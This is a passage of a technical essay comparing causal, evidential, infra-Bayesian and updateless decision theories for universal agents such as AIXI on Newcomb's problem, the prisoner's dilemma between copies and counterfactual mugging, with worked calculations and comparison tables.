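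In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to commit before Omega makes its forecast, which may be long before the coin toss. Suppose Omega read the agent's source code a year ago and will toss the coin tonight. Committing this morning lowers a causal agent's expected reward by $50, because it takes on a 50% chance of paying $100 and can no longer influence the forecast. An updateless agent would still plan to pay.

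### Treating an action as evidence

The contract example is part of Everitt, Leike and Hutter's attempt to extend causal and evidential decision theory to agents that act many times. In their setup, the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. The model contains a hidden state s, which can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. It also assigns a probability μ(a | s, h) to each possible action a after history h. None of these probabilities may be zero, because an agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible.

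In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. The model assumes that the agent takes one box 99% of the time if the box is full and 1% of the time if it is empty. To predict its next percept, the agent averages over hidden states, and each theory gives them different weights:

- Causal: μ(s | h)
- Action-evidential: μ(s | h, a), where a is the next action
- Policy-evidential: μ(s | h, π), where π is the agent's policy for all its remaining cycles

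If the box is equally likely to be full or empty at the start, a causal agent assigns probability 0.5 to the box being full, whatever it is about to do. Both evidential agents raise this probability to 0.99 when they consider taking one box and lower it to 0.01 when they consider taking both.

Causal decision theory has no separate policy version. By Proposition 7, a causal agent predicts the same next percept whether it intervenes on its next action alone or on every action its policy prescribes for the rest of its life. An intervention removes the factors μ(a | s, h) from the model, so the agent's actions carry no information about s. The probabilities of the later percepts then sum to one, so only the intervention on the next action affects the prediction. Choosing whole policies therefore doesn't help a causal agent with a predictor that has already made its forecast.

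An evidential agent can act differently when it considers its whole policy. In one example, an agent has a parasite with probability 0.5. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4, and an infected agent that skips the doctor loses 10. Among agents that skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten, but infected ones meet it only 20% of the time. Petting the kitten gives a reward of 1. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents 20%. Petting doesn't cause the infection, but an evidential agent refuses to pet, whether or not it considers its whole policy, because petting would be evidence that it is infected.

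The policy-evidential agent counts this refusal as favorable evidence before it meets a kitten, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5, which is better than paying the fee. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the refusal until a kitten appears, so it values skipping the doctor at −4.3 and pays the fee.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem unlikely by planning to do something out of character whenever it rains. They answer that most such plans would not be time-consistent, because the agent would not want to follow them once it rained. But this answer doesn't cover actions that have no effect. In the doctor example, an infected agent that meets no kitten still takes a second action, which changes nothing. In the model, each option for that action has probability 1/2. If one option were extremely unlikely instead, the agent could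 plan to take it, which would make it seem almost impossible to be infected and meet no kitten. The loss from skipping the doctor would then seem to be only about 0.5.

They also implemented the three theories and compared their decisions.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
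| Newcomb with a chance to look first | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten and doctor | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

Everitt, Leike and Hutter judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents get. By this standard, causal agents do badly in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents do badly in the kitten problems, so they conclude that neither theory is the final answer. A causal theorist would dispute the standard because, as noted earlier, a predictor can reward irrational agents.

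They also point out that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between two agents running the same source code. A modeller can substitute for this connection by including the shared program in the hidden state. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose the copy makes the same move as the agent with probability q. An evidential agent then values cooperating at 3q and defecting at q + 5(1 − q), so it cooperates if q is above 5/7.

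### A universal prior over actions and percepts

In these examples, the modeller specifies how the agent's actions relate to the hidden state. A universal agent would have to get this relation from its prior. The most direct method is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and apply Solomonoff's universal mixture to all of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

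Each hypothesis ν now predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When joint AIXI considers action a after history h, it gives ν the weight

w(ν | h, a) = w(ν) · ν(h, a) / Σ(ν′) w(ν′) · ν′(h, a).

Here ν(h, a) is the probability that ν assigns to the whole sequence of past actions and percepts followed by a. A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the action a high probability. Ordinary AIXI changes its weights only in response to percepts.

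Suppose joint AIXI faces Newcomb's problem with two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the agent takes one box with probability 0.9 and the opaque box is full. Under the second, the agent takes one box with probability 0.1 and the opaque box is empty. Joint AIXI treats its action as evidence, so the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000, so it takes one box. An agent that ignored its action as evidence would compare $500,000 for one box with $501,000 for two and take both boxes.

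This evidence disappears if the agent's prior treats its policy and its environment as independent. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain about its own policy but has a prior of this kind.

Joint AIXI is also harder to analyse than AIXI. Its actions come from an uncomputable calculation, so its own behaviour may not match any hypothesis in its prior. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider an adversary that picks the actions in an environment where actions and rewards are single bits and the reward always equals the action, a rule a person would quickly notice. They prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture can't fail in this way, because it contains "the reward equals the action" as a hypothesis with a fixed positive weight.

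No computer program could generate these troublesome action sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also show that Solomonoff's normalisation lets the agent learn any deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the agent's actions. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

### Agents that include themselves in the world

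*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from the same idea, but its hypotheses can include the agent itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues call each hypothesis a universe. A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts together, and may contain other agents that are trying to predict this one. To keep the predictions consistent, the paper introduces the reflective universal inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. It lets a universal predictor consider worlds where other agents use the same predictor.

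The agent updates on its actions as well as its percepts, then plans using the action-evidential rule. Meulemans and colleagues set policy-evidential theory aside because it was hard to formalise in their setting and less like how current foundation models make predictions.

They show how two such agents can come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

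Let m_k be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds when its opponent does the same. After k rounds of joint defection, the copy hypothesis has needed one policy to behave in this way, while the independent hypothesis has needed two. The odds are therefore

α · m_k : (1 − α) · m_k², or α : (1 − α) · m_k.

If the other player is a copy, cooperating brings 1 more than defecting. If it is independent, cooperating brings 1 less, whatever the other player does. The agent should therefore cooperate as soon as

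α / (1 − α) > m_k.

With α = 0.2, the left side is 0.25. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both agents defect for three rounds and then cooperate forever. But if policies that always defect against a defector have a prior weight of 0.3, m_k never falls below 0.3, so the agents never cooperate, even though they are exact copies.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because a program for two identical agents is about half as long as a program for two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links some policies to some environments, and that these links can be arbitrarily strong. The theorem does not show that the prior strongly links any particular agent to the opponent it meets.

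Their work also defines a new kind of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering a different move holds the other players' policies fixed. In an embedded equilibrium, all players share a "dependency distribution", which specifies what the others would probably do if one player deviated. For two copies, this distribution can contain only matching moves. A player who considers defecting then expects a payoff of 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium even though it is not a Nash equilibrium. But the definition takes the distribution as an input, and a causal theorist would supply a different one, so this result doesn't settle the dispute with them.

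In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent can have its own beliefs about what would happen if it deviated, as long as its beliefs match what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium in infinitely repeated games if they see each other's moves, know their own payoffs and give some prior weight to the true universe. If all the agents also share the same beliefs, they approach an embedded equilibrium. In the more general setting where agents must learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs, so almost nothing follows from being in one. For example, an agent may keep to its policy because it wrongly expects that deviating would be disastrous.

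Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy under the same condition on α, if α is its prior weight for an environment that copies its move. This is the program that let two AIXIs cooperate earlier. The ordinary and embedded agents behave the same way, but the ordinary agent falsely believes that its move causes the other player's move, while the embedded agent treats its move as evidence about a similar agent.

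### Why these agents still refuse to pay

Everitt, Leike and Hutter did not test their theories on counterfactual mugging, but a similar case is Newcomb's problem with a chance to look in the opaque box before choosing. A policy-evidential agent initially values looking and then taking one box at $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But if it looks and sees the million, it prefers to take both boxes for $1,001,000. It foresees this, so it avoids looking. In the version with transparent boxes, where the agent has no choice about looking, it would take both.

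For action-evidential agents, a more general argument shows that they refuse to pay Omega. Meulemans and colleagues point out that their agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain of a single environment, whose next percept has the probability

ρ(e | h, a).

Here ρ is the mixture of all universes, conditioned on h and a. The expression contains the history and the next action but not the rest of the policy, so this environment is action-driven. The proof that planning and replanning agree therefore applies, and the extra term X is zero. The agent expects the same chance of a gift after tails whatever it plans to do after heads, so it plans from the start to refuse, and it refuses when asked. The same argument applies to joint AIXI and the action-evidential agent of Everitt, Leike and Hutter.

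This argument also applies to policy-evidential theory, even though that theory conditions on the agent's later actions. Conditioning on a policy here keeps only the runs in which every action the agent takes agrees with that policy. If the coin lands tails, Omega never asks for money, so the run is compatible with both paying and refusing. Suppose the model initially assigns equal probability to Omega forecasting that the agent will pay and that it will refuse. The agent then assigns the same probability to receiving the gift under either policy, so it sees no benefit in planning to pay. Even if other initial probabilities made planning to pay look attractive, the agent would still refuse after heads, because the tails branch would then have probability zero.

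These verdicts assume that the game happens once, without an earlier commitment, and that Omega does not simulate the agent.

### Judging sets of hypotheses by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Aryal and colleagues' agent, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent values each policy by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set for that policy. It can represent a predictor with the Nirvana trick, in which each hypothesis includes a fixed forecast of what the agent will do and assigns unlimited reward if the agent ever contradicts it.

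| Hypothesis | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor forecast one box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited |
| Predictor forecast both boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 |
| Worst case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent never receives the unlimited reward. The reward serves only to stop a false forecast from being the worst case, so each policy gets the value it would have if the predictor had forecast it correctly. Each hypothesis responds only to actions the agent has taken, so a set of action-driven environments can replace a policy-dependent one.

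The same construction works for the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Under one hypothesis, the copy cooperates and the agent gets unlimited reward if it defects. Under the other, the copy defects and the agent gets unlimited reward if it cooperates. With the rewards used earlier, the worst case is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. This result depends on the set of hypotheses linking the two moves. If the set allowed the copy to make either move regardless of what the agent did, the worst case would be 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent would defect.

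In counterfactual mugging, the two hypotheses are that Omega predicted the agent would pay and that Omega predicted it would refuse. Omega asks for money half the time under both, so the agent has a 50% chance of contradicting a false prediction. Contradicting it earns unlimited reward, which makes the expected reward under a false prediction unlimited too. The worst case is therefore the hypothesis with the correct prediction, where the expected reward is $4,950 for paying and zero for refusing.

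The agent keeps this ranking after heads because its update stores the value of the tails branch in the offset described earlier. For every hypothesis in the set, the offset plus the value of the remaining branch equals the hypothesis's value at the start. The worst case therefore doesn't change, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

The device fails when a false forecast prevents the situation that would test it. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor that forecasts two-boxing leaves the million out. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the forecast, and it gets only $1,000. Every policy has this same worst case, including the policy of leaving the $1,000 behind when the box is full, so the agent has no reason to prefer that policy.

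A small chance of error solves the problem. If the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time and wrongly empties it just as often, an agent that would leave the $1,000 has some chance of contradicting a false forecast. Its policy is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

An untested forecast does no harm if it favors the agent. A perfect blackmailer who forecasts refusal makes no threat, so an agent that would pay can't prove him wrong. But the worst case for paying is still a threat and a loss of 10, while the worst case for refusing is zero, so an agent that compares worst cases refuses. The bank with a brain scanner is harder to handle because it refuses the loan if it forecasts default, and an honest borrower then can't prove it wrong.

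The forecast must also be specific enough for an action to contradict it. Either choice is compatible with a forecast that the agent will take one box with probability 0.5. The device therefore can't express a single round of Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, in which the reward depends on the agent's exact probabilities.

A universal version could weight each computable set of hypotheses based on its description length. It would have to exclude any set that lacks a matching forecast for some policy. If a set contained only "the predictor forecast one box", for example, taking both boxes would have unlimited value, and even a tiny weight on that set would outweigh everything else in the prior.

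### An updateless agent with a universal prior

A more direct way to combine AIXI with updateless decision theory is to let each program q in the universal prior describe a whole world, including the agent. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, π).

U(q, π) is the utility of the world that q would produce if the agent's policy were π. The weights never change. If the agent can calculate U, it takes one box, cooperates with its copies and can pay Omega, because a forecast or a copy is another part of q that depends on π.

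This agent is incomputable, but every world in its prior is computable, so no program q can contain the agent. If U counted only worlds that run the agent itself, its choice would affect none of them, and all policies would tie.

We can avoid the tie by letting a program call the policy as a subroutine, as the extended environments of Alexander and colleagues do. With a fixed lifetime and finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them has the highest value. But a predictor then counts in V as responding to the agent only if the program calls π explicitly. A predictor that runs a close approximation of the agent, or proves a theorem about it, would count as independent. Dai's unfinished "mathematical intuition subroutine" was meant to estimate this kind of dependence.

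Another difficulty is that AIXI maximises the rewards in its own percepts, so if a world contains several instances of the agent and they get different rewards, V needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a policy of choosing A leads to one instance with a reward of 6, and a policy of choosing B leads to three instances with a reward of 3 each. Adding the rewards gives 6 for A and 9 for B, while averaging them gives 6 and 3. Dai's theory needs no such rule because it starts with a utility function over whole worlds, but someone still has to choose that function.

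The universal prior doesn't guarantee that the agent pays Omega, either, because the prior also contains No-mega, the predictor that rewards refusal. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent pays only if No-mega has less than 49.5% of Omega's weight. If No-mega's program is one bit longer than Omega's, No-mega has 50% of Omega's weight and the agent refuses, but at two bits longer it has 25% and the agent pays.

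Everitt, Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that no one had yet explicitly formalised updateless decision theory. Ten years later, Wyeth and Hutter left it out of their work on embedded versions of AIXI because they considered it a more extreme departure from the framework.

The table compares the proposals. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from a theory's definitions instead of taken from a publication.

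| Agent | Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Dilemma between copies | Counterfactual mugging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal, with early commitment | One box if it commits before the forecast, otherwise both | Cooperates if it commits before the copying, otherwise defects* | Pays if it commits in time, otherwise refuses |
| Action-evidential | One box | Cooperates if its model links the copies closely enough* | Refuses* |
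| Policy-evidential | One box | Cooperates if its model links the copies closely enough* | Refuses* |
| Joint AIXI | One box if its prior links action and forecast* | Cooperates if its prior links the copies* | Refuses* |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | One box if its prior links action and forecast* | Cooperates if it gives identical copies enough weight | Refuses* |
| Infra-Bayesian | One box if the predictor is accurate enough | Cooperates if its hypotheses link the moves* | Pays* |
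| Updateless, with a universal prior | One box if it can calculate the dependence* | Cooperates if it can calculate the dependence* | Pays unless rival predictors have too much weight* |
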